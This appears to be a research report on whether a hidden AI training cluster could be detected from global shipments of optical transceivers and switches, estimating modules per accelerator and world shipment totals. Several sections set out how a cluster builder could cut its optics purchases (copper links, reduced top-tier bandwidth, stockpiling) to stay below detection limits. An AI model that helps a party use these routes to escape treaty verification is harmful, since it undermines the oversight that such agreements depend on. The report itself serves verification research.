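# Detecting a hidden AI training cluster from optical transceiver and switch shipments

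## What a hidden training cluster is and why its network purchases might reveal it

A large AI model is trained on thousands of specialised chips that work together on one calculation and need a dense network of optical links to stay synchronised. The parts for that network are sold on an open world market. If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would want to know whether anyone had secretly built such a cluster, and they could conceivably find out by looking for its network parts among the world's purchases. Even a cluster of 100,000 chips would account for only about one in a hundred of the optical modules shipped in a year, because it needs a few hundred thousand and suppliers ship tens of millions (own arithmetic: 300,000 divided by 30 million). No published study directly establishes how large a cluster must be for its purchases to stand out from ordinary demand, so an answer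 has to draw on both network engineering and trade statistics.

### The network inside a training cluster

An accelerator is a chip for AI computing, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. A training cluster is a group of accelerators that jointly adjust one model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator or small group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to calculate how the parameters should change. The accelerators must then exchange and average their results before the next step can begin, and they do no useful work while they wait for the exchange. Training repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

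A rough calculation shows why the links must be fast. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the proposed change to each parameter takes two bytes. One full set of changes is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries it in 4 seconds, a link of 25 gigabits per second in 64 seconds, and a home connection of 1 gigabit per second in about 27 minutes (own arithmetic). Real systems spread the transfer over many links and overlap it with computing, so actual delays are shorter, but the ratio between fast and slow links stays the same.

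The back-end network connects accelerators to one another during training. It is separate from the line that connects the building to the internet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for checking what declared clusters do, concentrates on that outside line, which it calls the north-south uplink. The owner of a hidden cluster could use a low-capacity uplink, since training data can arrive slowly in advance. Reducing the capacity of the back-end network, however, would slow training or require a different way of training.

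Copper cable can carry data only a few metres at the speeds a training cluster uses. Over longer distances, the data has to travel as light through glass fibre. Every optical link needs a transceiver at each end, a plug-in module about the size of a finger that turns electrical signals into light and back. Current modules run at 400, 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, written as 400G, 800G and 1.6T.

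A switch is a box with many ports that passes data from any port to any other. A 64-port switch can connect at most 64 accelerators. To connect more, the builder adds a second layer of switches, called a switch tier. Each lower switch then uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the upper tier, so the network can connect up to 2,048 accelerators (own arithmetic: 64 lower switches with 32 accelerators each). A third tier raises the limit to 65,536 (own arithmetic: 64 groups of 32 lower switches, each with 32 accelerators). Data between distant accelerators has to pass through every tier, so larger clusters need more links, and therefore more transceivers, per accelerator.

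### Who would hide a cluster, and how large it might be

A hidden cluster is a group of networked accelerators, large enough to matter under an agreement, that its owner has not declared. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed on this point. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point) and monitor runs above 10^22. Owners would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator that researchers in this field commonly use as a unit of computing power.

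Whoever secretly trains a stronger model while others hold back gains a commercial or military lead, and a company might also train in secret because it expects to be refused a licence. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist today, but they worry that governments will build them once they take the strategic stakes seriously. They also expect the US and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. The price limits who could build such a cluster. At the draft's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and power (own arithmetic).

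The rest of this report uses clusters of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 accelerators as reference points. These sizes match the limits in actual proposals fairly well. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals. Some limit the total computation in a training run, and others limit a cluster's speed in FLOP per second. The proposal by Miotti and colleagues requires a licence from 10^17 FLOP per second and prohibits anything above 10^19, while Aguirre's sets those thresholds at 10^18 and 10^20. Dividing these speed limits by the speed of one H100, about 989 trillion operations per second, converts them into numbers of chips.

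| Accelerators (as H100s) | Nearest proposed speed limit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Aguirre's licensing threshold | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Miotti and colleagues' prohibition | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Aguirre's prohibition | under 3 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | ten times the highest limit | 17 minutes | 12 days |

I matched the sizes to the limits and calculated the last column and the 17-minute figure; the other times come from Scher and colleagues. All the times assume that the chips run at full rated speed, which real training does not achieve, so the true times are longer. The two right-hand columns show how the size of cluster a violator needs depends on the limit. With 1,000 accelerators, a violator could exceed the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues in a couple of weeks. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre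 prohibit only runs above 10^27, and a violator would need closer to 100,000 accelerators to exceed that limit quickly.

A cluster at the 16-H100 threshold is far too small to show up in a count of world shipments. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, and the links between them take a few dozen transceivers at most. A million chips is roughly the most that anyone could plausibly hide at present. Koopmanschap and Barten start from estimates that the world holds 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They expect that further work could trace all but around a million of the rest.

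Agreements would count computing power, but a network connects physical chips, and a newer chip does the work of several H100s. *Google Omaha* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Computing power would grow about 4.5-fold while electrical power grew 1.7-fold (own arithmetic). A violator with the newest chips could therefore exceed a given threshold with fewer accelerators, and probably fewer transceivers, than the H100 figures suggest.

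### Where the idea of watching purchases comes from

The practice of looking for hidden programs through their purchases predates AI policy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies monitor trade in nuclear equipment, because certain purchases can indicate an intention to build weapons. They have used informants, intercepted shipments and shared intelligence. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by requiring Iran to report a wide range of its nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body.

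Purchases of a fairly ordinary product can provide evidence, as a case in Baker's notes shows. Between 2002 and 2006 Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the end use as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, which the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. The purchase was suspicious because the paperwork contradicted Syria's explanation, and nothing in the account suggests that the amount was unusual in the world barite trade. The IAEA learned of the reactor from Western intelligence agencies after the bombing, not from the purchase. The case therefore better supports using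 purchase records to corroborate a suspicion than using them to find an unknown site.

Baker applies the method to AI mostly at chip factories, where monitors would look for undeclared purchases of chip-making machines and materials. For data centres, he only lists monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run them as one way to find undeclared ones. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more specific. They suggest searching customs data for a sudden surge in imports of GPUs "or other critical components" into a region, far beyond what its declared facilities need. This is the outline of a statistical test, but they do not give a threshold. They note that a state could evade it by making its chips at home or using older ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using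 the public statements and private documents of data-centre suppliers, because data centres contain many specialised parts besides AI chips. They class this as a supplement, along with other methods they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to stand alone, but they add that the effort of evasion may itself expose a violator to informants.

None of these three passages names optical parts or gives a detection limit, meaning the smallest purchase the method could be expected to find. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes a little closer. It counts networking equipment as AI hardware, and its register of declared clusters would include the interconnects, so inspectors would have a list of what those clusters use. Scher and colleagues also rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 H100s. But they base that rating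 on judgment rather than calculation, and the tracking they describe relies on the sales records of chip makers, distributors and server builders. In the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the methods for finding hidden capacity range from satellites to whistleblowers, with no category for equipment purchases.

Chips are more obvious to track than network parts because so few companies can make them. Network parts matter mainly where chip records fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even accurate sales records may omit these chips, but someone who wants to train on them still has to connect them, and may have done less to disguise the order for switches and transceivers.

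Network purchases may still fail to reveal a hidden cluster. Ordinary data centres buy the same modules, often in far greater numbers. Someone who stocked up years ago, before anyone was monitoring purchases, would not need to buy any. The need for fast links could also weaken. Baker and colleagues point to the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to make any threshold harder to maintain.

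### Telling a signal from ordinary variation

A landlord who suspects a leaking pipe faces a small version of the analyst's problem. Her block of flats normally uses 100 cubic metres of water a week. This is the baseline, the amount she would expect if there were no leak. The baseline for transceivers is the purchases an analyst would expect if there were no hidden cluster. Actual water use typically varies by 5 cubic metres in either direction as tenants travel or do more washing. This variation is noise, and so is any error in the meter or in her estimate of normal use.

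She decides to call a plumber whenever the weekly reading exceeds 108. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, about one in twenty weeks without a leak will still exceed 108 and cause a false alarm. A leak of 8 cubic metres a week raises the average reading to 108, so the detection probability, the share of weeks in which the leak triggers a call, is only half. The leak has to reach 16 cubic metres a week for the detection probability to be about 95 per cent (own arithmetic). Her detection limit is therefore 16 cubic metres a week, the smallest leak that her test finds with a stated probability at a stated rate of false alarms. If she raises the alarm level to save on plumbers, the detection limit rises too.

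The detection limit is a little over three times the noise in the shipment forecast, regardless of the cluster's absolute size. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators may be large enough to matter politically and still be undetectable in a market whose yearly total nobody can predict to within a few per cent. Past shipment totals may also include a hidden cluster's purchases. An analyst who projects those totals forward will treat the purchases as normal, so similar purchases in later years will not show up as an excess.

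### Three observers

How much noise remains depends on what the observer is allowed to see. An outsider works with published figures such as company accounts, market estimates and trade statistics. Patient outsiders can learn a good deal. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026), for example, estimates the power and computing capacity of 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's work on large sites had located facilities with only 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. An outsider can see roughly how many transceivers the industry sold, but seldom who received them.

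A government that can demand company records can see much more. It can require suppliers within its jurisdiction to hand over their order books, which show who ordered what, how much, and where and when it was to be delivered. It can then set aside the orders of large cloud buyers such as Google or Microsoft and examine the rest. But it cannot compel suppliers outside its jurisdiction, and if the government itself is hiding the cluster, these powers do not help other countries find it.

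The third observer is an inspectorate with agreed access to order books in every participating country and to the modules themselves. No such inspectorate exists for AI hardware. Scher and colleagues propose an international technical body for their agreement, with spot checks on samples of sales data instead of a full review. Baker describes a precedent for inspecting the modules: nuclear inspectors use serial numbers to track missiles and fuel assemblies. Transceivers also carry serial numbers, so an inspectorate could pick one from a supplier's records, ask the buyer to produce that transceiver, and send someone to check it.

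## Working out how many transceivers and switches a cluster needs

All three observers need to estimate what a hidden cluster would have to buy. They can do this from the reference designs that equipment makers publish, which are full plans, with parts lists, for clusters of particular sizes. NVIDIA's current design works out to 2.5 transceivers per accelerator for clusters of up to about 10,000 accelerators, and 3.5 for larger ones. The real ratio could be a third of that or more than double, depending on how the owner connects the machines.

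### Counting the parts in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA (2025) describes a cluster of DGX B300 servers, each with eight accelerators, connected by InfiniBand, a networking technology that NVIDIA sells for large computers. Each accelerator has its own 800-gigabit link to a leaf switch, a switch in the lowest tier. Leaf switches connect to spine switches, which form the second tier. Every switch has 144 ports, and a leaf switch uses 72 for accelerators and 72 for the spine. The network is therefore full-bandwidth, meaning that a leaf switch can pass traffic to the spine as fast as its accelerators send it.

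NVIDIA gives counts for five sizes. The last column is own arithmetic, explained below.

| Servers | Accelerators | Leaf switches | Spine switches | Cables in each of two layers | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 576 | 8 | 4 | 576 | 1,440 |
| 144 | 1,152 | 16 | 8 | 1,152 | 2,880 |
| 288 | 2,304 | 32 | 18 | 2,304 | 5,760 |
| 576 | 4,608 | 64 | 36 | 4,608 | 11,520 |
| 1,296 | 10,368 | 144 | 72 | 10,368 | 25,920 |

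The accelerator count in the bottom row corrects NVIDIA's printed figure of 9,216. With eight accelerators each, 1,296 servers have 10,368, which is also the number of cables in each layer. The matching table for the newer Rubin servers, in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, lists 9,216 accelerators for 1,152 servers, so the 9,216 printed for the B300 is almost certainly an error.

Each cable has two ends, so the bottom row has 41,472 cable ends, or four per accelerator (own arithmetic: 10,368 cables × 2 layers × 2 ends). The number of modules is smaller because a module on a switch serves two cables. For the cluster of 4,608 accelerators, NVIDIA lists 4,608 modules on the servers, 2,304 (misprinted as 2,034) on the leaf ports that face the servers, and 4,608 on the links between leaf and spine. The total is 11,520, or 2.5 per accelerator (own arithmetic). The correct leaf-port figure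 is 2,304 because 4,608 cables at two per module need that many modules. The Rubin parts list, NVIDIA's *Major Components*, repeats the misprint and the other back-end counts, so the ratio of 2.5 also applies to the next generation of servers.

A server module carries one 800-gigabit link, so it is an 800G module. NVIDIA does not state a speed for the switch modules, but each carries two 800-gigabit links, which makes it a 1.6T module. Each accelerator in a two-tier network therefore needs one 800G module and one and a half 1.6T modules.

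Two tiers of these switches can join at most 10,368 accelerators (own arithmetic: 144 leaf switches × 72 accelerators). A third tier raises the limit to 746,496 (own arithmetic: 72 × 72 × 144). It also adds one cable per accelerator, whose two ends together require one 1.6T module, so the number of transceivers per accelerator rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

The number of switches follows from the same port counts. The bottom row has 144 leaf and 72 spine switches, 216 in all. For 100,000 accelerators, the lowest tier needs 100,000 ÷ 72, or about 1,389 switches, and the middle tier needs the same number. The top tier has no links going up, so all 144 ports on each switch face down and about 694 switches are enough. The total is roughly 3,500 (own arithmetic).

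A million accelerators are too many for a three-tier network. A fourth tier would fit them all and raise the ratio to 4.5, but the owner would more likely build several networks of about 100,000 accelerators each and connect them with far fewer links. The estimate for a million accelerators therefore keeps the three-tier ratio.

| Accelerators | 800G modules | 1.6T modules | All modules | Switches | Cost of modules |
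|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 24 | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 210 | $10 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 | 3,500 | $145 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 3,500,000 | 35,000 | $1.4 billion |

All figures in this table are this report's own calculations and cover only the back-end network. The switch count for 1,000 accelerators comes from NVIDIA's row for 1,152 accelerators, because NVIDIA advises building the network in whole blocks of 72 servers.

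The cost column is the least reliable. It uses an average price of about $410 per module, which is the $26 billion market that TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts for 2026 divided by its forecast of 63 million modules of 800G or faster. Borecraft's *InP is the real chokepoint behind every 1.6T optical module*, a post on a technology site, relays both figures, and Compound Semiconductor's *AI optical transceiver market to reach $26b in 2026* confirms the revenue. The two figures may not cover the same products, and a buyer who needs mostly 1.6T modules will pay more than the average. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that modules that work over 500 metres or more could cost 2.5 times as much in 2024 as those limited to about 50 metres. Prices normally fall from year to year, but Cignal AI's *Datacom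 Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports that component shortages are slowing the decline.

Switches add to the cost, and an older estimate gives a rough total. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, priced a cluster of 1,024 H100s built to NVIDIA's plan at about $318,000 per server without storage, including about $270,000 for the server itself. The difference is $6,000 per accelerator for networks, racks and other shared equipment (own arithmetic). At that rate, the shared equipment for 100,000 accelerators would cost $600 million, and somewhat more with a third tier. Both estimates are small beside the roughly $3.1 billion for the H100s themselves, so someone who can afford the chips can also afford to buy modules early or pay a middleman extra for them.

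### The same bandwidth from different parts

Cisco (2026) publishes a current design with a much higher transceiver count. It uses racks of 72 NVIDIA GB300 accelerators, connected within each rack by copper cables. Patel and Nishball (2024) argue in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* that this copper does not reduce the number of transceivers per accelerator, because each accelerator still has its own port to the network outside the rack. They were responding to some investors who expected demand for optics to collapse after NVIDIA announced the first racks of this type. Cisco's tables support their argument. A two-tier network for 4,608 accelerators needs 18,432 transceivers, or four per accelerator, and a three-tier network for 36,864 accelerators needs 221,184, or six per accelerator (own arithmetic for the totals and ratios).

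Cisco's design needs more modules than NVIDIA's because it uses 800G modules everywhere, so each 800-gigabit cable end takes a whole module. Both designs need the same total module capacity per accelerator, 3,200 gigabits per second with two tiers and 4,800 with three (own arithmetic: for NVIDIA's three tiers, 800 + 2.5 × 1,600; for Cisco's, 6 × 800). An analyst who knows the module speeds in an order should therefore add up the capacity instead of counting modules. If only the number of modules is known, an order of 350,000 could be for a three-tier cluster of 100,000 accelerators or one of about 58,000 (own arithmetic: 350,000 ÷ 6).

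Switch counts vary even more. Cisco's switch has 64 ports of 800 gigabits, while NVIDIA's has 144. Cisco lists 4,160 switches for the back-end network of 36,864 accelerators. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would need about 11,300 switches, more than three times as many as in NVIDIA's design (own arithmetic).

The largest training clusters now avoid the third tier. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft do this. They split each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit links and send each link to a separate network, called a plane. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits can instead offer 512 ports at 100 gigabits. A leaf switch then has 256 links down and 256 up, and a spine switch can reach 512 leaf switches. Two tiers can therefore join 131,072 accelerators (512 × 256), whereas the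 same switches at 800 gigabits could join only 65,536 with three tiers.

According to Araujo and colleagues, a multi-plane network needs two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches that a three-tier network would. That means four 800G modules per accelerator instead of six. If the switches took 1.6T modules, the network would need 2.5 modules per accelerator, the same as in NVIDIA's two-tier design (own arithmetic). A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would thus need 250,000 to 400,000 modules and about 4,700 switches.

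These networks are already in use. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports their use at the company's site in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, and Araujo and colleagues report a training job on 75,000 accelerators. OpenAI has also released the protocol that spreads data across the planes, so the builder of a hidden cluster could use it too with compatible network cards.

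### Copper links and reduced bandwidth

A builder can cut the count much further by replacing optical links with copper ones. In NVIDIA's layout, the eight accelerators in a server connect to eight different leaf switches. Matching accelerators in different servers can then exchange data through a single switch, but the leaf switches have to be in separate racks, some of them up to 50 metres away. Patel and Nishball describe an alternative that puts the leaf switch in the middle of the servers' own rack, close enough for copper cables. In a cluster of 98,304 H100s, copper would replace 98,304 transceivers.

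That figure covers only the server end of the links. Copper also removes the modules at the leaf end, another 0.5 per accelerator in the current NVIDIA design. In total, copper then removes 1.5 modules per accelerator, reducing the count from 2.5 to 1 in a two-tier network and from 3.5 to 2 in a three-tier network (own arithmetic).

This layout can slow the network, because all eight accelerators in a server connect to one leaf switch and must share the same links to the spine. Patel and Nishball simulated such a network and found considerable congestion, though it could still reach full speed at times. They advise cloud companies against it because customers who share a cluster would slow one another down. The owner of a hidden cluster would probably run one job at a time and might accept the slower speed, especially since the layout saves about 35 per cent of the cost of the back-end network.

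A small cluster can avoid the penalty if the builder keeps optical links to the servers but puts the leaf and spine switches in adjacent racks and connects them with copper. This lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.5 (own arithmetic). Patel and Nishball have seen similar layouts in production, though the thick copper cables bend poorly and can block airflow.

The second way to save transceivers and switches is to give the top tier less bandwidth. The 2024 study of 100,000 H100s divides the cluster into four islands of 24,576 accelerators, each with its own full-bandwidth network. The tier that joins the islands has only a seventh of the bandwidth inside them. Meta had already used the same ratio in clusters of up to 32,000 accelerators. This works for training because the heaviest traffic is between accelerators working on the same copy of the model, and the owner can keep each copy within an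 island. Only the traffic for averaging results between copies has to cross the top tier.

With current 144-port switches, an island could hold about 10,000 accelerators on two tiers. A third tier at one-seventh of full bandwidth would add 0.14 transceiver modules per accelerator, compared with 1 at full bandwidth. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then need about 264,000 modules instead of 350,000. Using copper to connect the accelerators to the leaf switches would reduce the total to about 114,000 by this report's own arithmetic (1 + 0.14 = 1.14 modules per accelerator).

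According to Patel and Nishball, nobody built full-bandwidth networks for very large clusters in 2024, because four tiers of switches would have cost too much. Multi-plane networks now provide full bandwidth with two tiers, so the owner of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators can practically build either a fast network with many modules or a slower one with few. The low count deserves serious consideration in any estimate, because an owner might choose it just to save money.

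A cluster can use even fewer than 1.14 modules per accelerator. Patel and Nishball recommend half bandwidth between leaf and spine for small clusters, which cuts the spine switches for 1,024 accelerators from 16 to 8. With copper links to the servers as well, the cluster would need only half a module per accelerator (own arithmetic). Some companies have also installed only four network cards in a server of eight accelerators, which halves the bandwidth leaving the server. Each cut in bandwidth slows communication further, and how much slowing a training run can tolerate depends on the model and the software.

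### Storage, front-end links and spares

A cluster also needs networks to load training data, save copies of the model and let staff manage the machines. For 4,608 accelerators with Ethernet storage, NVIDIA lists about 3,300 further modules of 400G or faster, or 0.7 per accelerator (own arithmetic). Cisco's parts list has more, with about 1 per accelerator in the two-tier design and 1.2 in the largest three-tier one (own arithmetic).

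Around 70 per cent of NVIDIA's extra modules are 400G (own arithmetic), so they are weaker evidence of a training cluster than the faster modules in the back-end network. The owner can also avoid most of them. Patel and Nishball recommend running storage over the front-end network, which connects to the internet and the management machines, with two 100-gigabit links per server. A count of modules that run at 400G or faster would not include the ones for those links.

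Transceivers fail often enough that a careful owner buys spares at the start. In their study of 100,000 H100s, Patel and Nishball suppose for illustration that each link between a server and its switch fails once in five years on average. With 100,000 such links, one would fail every 26 minutes, or about 20,000 a year (own arithmetic for the yearly figure). Most of these failures would not require a new module, since OpenAI reports that most failed links recover within a minute. None of these sources gives a usual number of spares, so the estimates below assume 5 per cent, or 17,500 spares for 350,000 modules.

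### A low, middle and high estimate

The low estimate is 1.2 modules per accelerator with spares, assuming copper links to the leaf switches and a top tier at a seventh of full bandwidth. The high estimate is 7.5 with spares, based on Cisco's complete parts list for three tiers. NVIDIA's design gives middle estimates of 2.5 for two tiers and 3.5 for three. All these figures are our own calculations.

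| Accelerators | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 2,500 | 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 10,500 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 100,000 | 120,000 | 350,000 | 750,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 million | 3.5 million | 7.5 million |

The two smaller clusters have slightly lower ratios in the low column because they don't need a third tier. In the high column, 1,000 accelerators fit on two of Cisco's tiers, but 10,000 need three.

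The middle column leaves out storage, front-end links and spares. This matters little for 100,000 accelerators, because the middle figure could be either too low or too high. Three full tiers with all the extras would take 4.4 modules per accelerator, but a multi-plane network with 1.6T switch modules would take about 3.4 with the same extras (own arithmetic). For the two smaller sizes, the middle figure is probably lower than the total the owner would buy. A complete purchase for 10,000 accelerators on NVIDIA's plan would be nearer 34,000 modules than 25,000. These ratios are for clusters of NVIDIA accelerators, and clusters of Google's TPUs have a different ratio.

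A low-optics design therefore cuts the number of modules a 100,000-accelerator cluster needs by about two-thirds, from 350,000 to 120,000. An analyst whose test can detect purchases of no fewer than 350,000 modules would miss that cluster. The owner could build a low-optics cluster of about 290,000 accelerators before its purchases reached that threshold (own arithmetic: 350,000 ÷ 1.2 modules per accelerator).

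## Counting how many transceivers and switches ship worldwide

In early 2026, suppliers were shipping data-centre transceivers of 400G or faster at a rate of about 80 million a year. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 350,000 of them, or about 0.4 per cent of a year's shipments (own arithmetic). The 80 million figure is an estimate, and counting a different set of modules could give 50 million or 500 million. The firms that track this market sell their full data to clients, so outsiders have to rely on press releases and news reports.

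### Four published estimates

The market research firm Cignal AI publishes the most relevant figures for detecting a training cluster, because it counts modules of 400G or faster for use inside data centres. Cignal AI (2026) reported in April that suppliers shipped over 42 million of these modules in 2025, up more than 80 per cent on 2024. They shipped almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 145 per cent on a year earlier. The firm expects shipments of 1.6T modules to exceed 10 million in 2026.

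TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) projects over 92 million optical transceivers in 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023, but doesn't define which speeds it includes. Its category is probably wider than Cignal AI's, because its 2023 figure is already higher than the 23 million or so modules that Cignal AI's growth rate implies for 2024 (own arithmetic: 42 million ÷ 1.8).

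Goldman Sachs forecasts 548 million optical modules of all speeds in 2026, according to *高盛大幅上调光模块市场预测* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Only 78 million of them, or 14 per cent, would run at 800G or faster, but these would bring in two-thirds of the revenue (own arithmetic). Most of the others presumably go into telephone and broadband networks and older data centres.

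LightCounting, another research firm, expects revenue from modules for Ethernet, the most common networking standard in data centres, to rise 73 per cent in 2026, according to C114通信网's *LightCounting：预计2026年以太网光模块市场增长73%* (2026), an article on a Chinese telecoms news site. The forecast does not include the number of modules. LightCounting also starts its count at a lower speed than Cignal AI does. LightCounting's report on AI clusters includes Ethernet modules from 100G upwards, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*.

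| Source | Published | Scope | Period | Modules | Count or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cignal AI | April 2026 | Data-centre modules, 400G or faster | 2025 | over 42 million | Count |
| Cignal AI | June 2026 | Data-centre modules, 400G or faster | First quarter of 2026 | almost 20 million | Count |
| Cignal AI | June 2026 | 1.6T data-centre modules | 2026 | over 10 million | Forecast |
| TrendForce | May 2026 | Optical transceivers, speeds undefined | 2023 | 26.5 million | Count |
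| TrendForce | May 2026 | Optical transceivers, speeds undefined | 2026 | over 92 million | Forecast |
| LightCounting, in C114通信网 | August 2026 | Ethernet modules | 2026 | revenue up 73% | Forecast |
| Goldman Sachs, in 财联社 | September 2026 | All modules | 2026 | 548 million | Forecast |
| Goldman Sachs, in 财联社 | September 2026 | 800G or faster | 2026 | 78.2 million | Forecast |

Cignal AI has since finished its report on the second quarter of 2026. The public summary, listed alongside Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways*, mentions record revenue and 1.6T modules shipping in volume but gives no total, so the first quarter is still the latest period with a public count.

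### How a tracker counts modules

A firm that tracks shipments starts with the suppliers. Cignal AI names 40 companies in its component report, and it updates a separate document, *2Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* (2026), as companies announce their quarterly results.

Company accounts usually give revenue, so the tracker has to work out the number of modules. Dell'Oro Group, which tracks network equipment, lists manufacturers' revenue, average prices and unit shipments for long-distance optical equipment (*Optical Transport Equipment Market Grew 15 Percent Year-over-Year in 2Q 2026*, 2026). Anyone who knows two of these can calculate the third, but a small error in the price has a large effect on the unit count. Innolight, the biggest supplier, earned more than $5 billion from data-centre optics in 2025, according to Cignal AI. Revenue of $5 billion would mean 12.5 million modules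 at an average price of $400, or 10 million at $500 (own arithmetic). A tracker can narrow the range by asking suppliers and large customers for their own numbers.

The published total also depends on which companies are counted. Cignal AI (2026) listed 37 companies in January and 40 by April, after adding Furukawa FITEL, O-Net Technologies and SONT Technology. Adding a supplier can raise the count even if the market has not grown. A bigger problem for an analyst is that a buyer could purchase modules from an unlisted maker without adding anything to the total.

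Outsourcing creates a risk of double counting. Coherent and Lumentum, two large American suppliers, increasingly have other manufacturers in Southeast Asia make their products, according to TrendForce. Adding those manufacturers' output to Coherent's and Lumentum's sales would count the same modules twice, while leaving out both figures would miss them.

Forecasts also require a model of demand. Goldman Sachs estimates how many modules each chip will use and how many racks of AI servers the industry will ship, which it puts at 55,000 in 2026. 财联社 reports that the bank expects twelve 1.6T modules per chip in a coming generation of Google's TPU servers, several times the ratio in NVIDIA's designs. Such a forecast can change by millions of modules if one large buyer chooses a different network.

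Forecasters also use suppliers' estimates, which vary widely. Goldman Sachs visited 15 Chinese optical companies before its latest forecast, according to 卜's article *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈* on a Chinese financial news site. The companies' estimates of world demand for 800G and 1.6T modules ranged from 130 million to 200 million. The bank forecast 144 million modules of 800G or faster for 2027 and 171 million for 2028.

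Shipments are a safer denominator than orders. LightCounting warns that companies are placing duplicate orders to secure scarce parts, while managers interviewed by Goldman Sachs said that every module shipped now goes into a working data centre. These claims could both be true, because a duplicate order can sit in a supplier's backlog without ever shipping. Shipments partly measure what factories can produce, however, since demand for fast data-centre optics exceeds supply by roughly 30 per cent, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*.

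### Comparing forecasts for the same speeds

Much of the apparent disagreement between the estimates arises because they cover different modules. Three firms publish unit figures, and each firm's figures can be used to estimate, at least roughly, 2026 shipments of modules that run at 800G or faster.

Cignal AI's figure for 2025 is 42 million modules, a mix of 400G and 800G. If half were 800G, that is 21 million. Cignal AI expects 800G modules to more than double in 2026, which would bring them to at least 42 million, and 1.6T modules add at least 10 million, for a minimum of 52 million at 800G or faster (own arithmetic). TrendForce's *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* (2026) puts these speeds at over 60 per cent of 2026 shipments. Applied to TrendForce's total of 92 million, that share gives at least 55 million (own arithmetic),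 which is consistent with the 63 million that Borecraft attributes to TrendForce. Goldman Sachs's figure is 78 million.

Cignal AI's figure for 800G modules, at least 42 million, is close to Goldman Sachs's 45 million. Almost all of the gap between the two forecasts is in 1.6T modules, where Cignal AI forecasts more than 10 million and Goldman Sachs 33 million. Cignal AI's figure is a minimum and three months older, so rapid growth may explain some of the difference. The public figures don't show how much comes from growth rather than from different definitions or assumptions.

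The gap matters to an analyst who looks only at the fastest modules. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators on NVIDIA's three-tier plan needs 250,000 modules of 1.6T. That would be 2.5 per cent of the world's supply if Cignal AI's minimum is right, but 0.8 per cent if Goldman Sachs's figure is right (own arithmetic). The builder could also avoid this test by using only 800G modules, as Cisco's design does.

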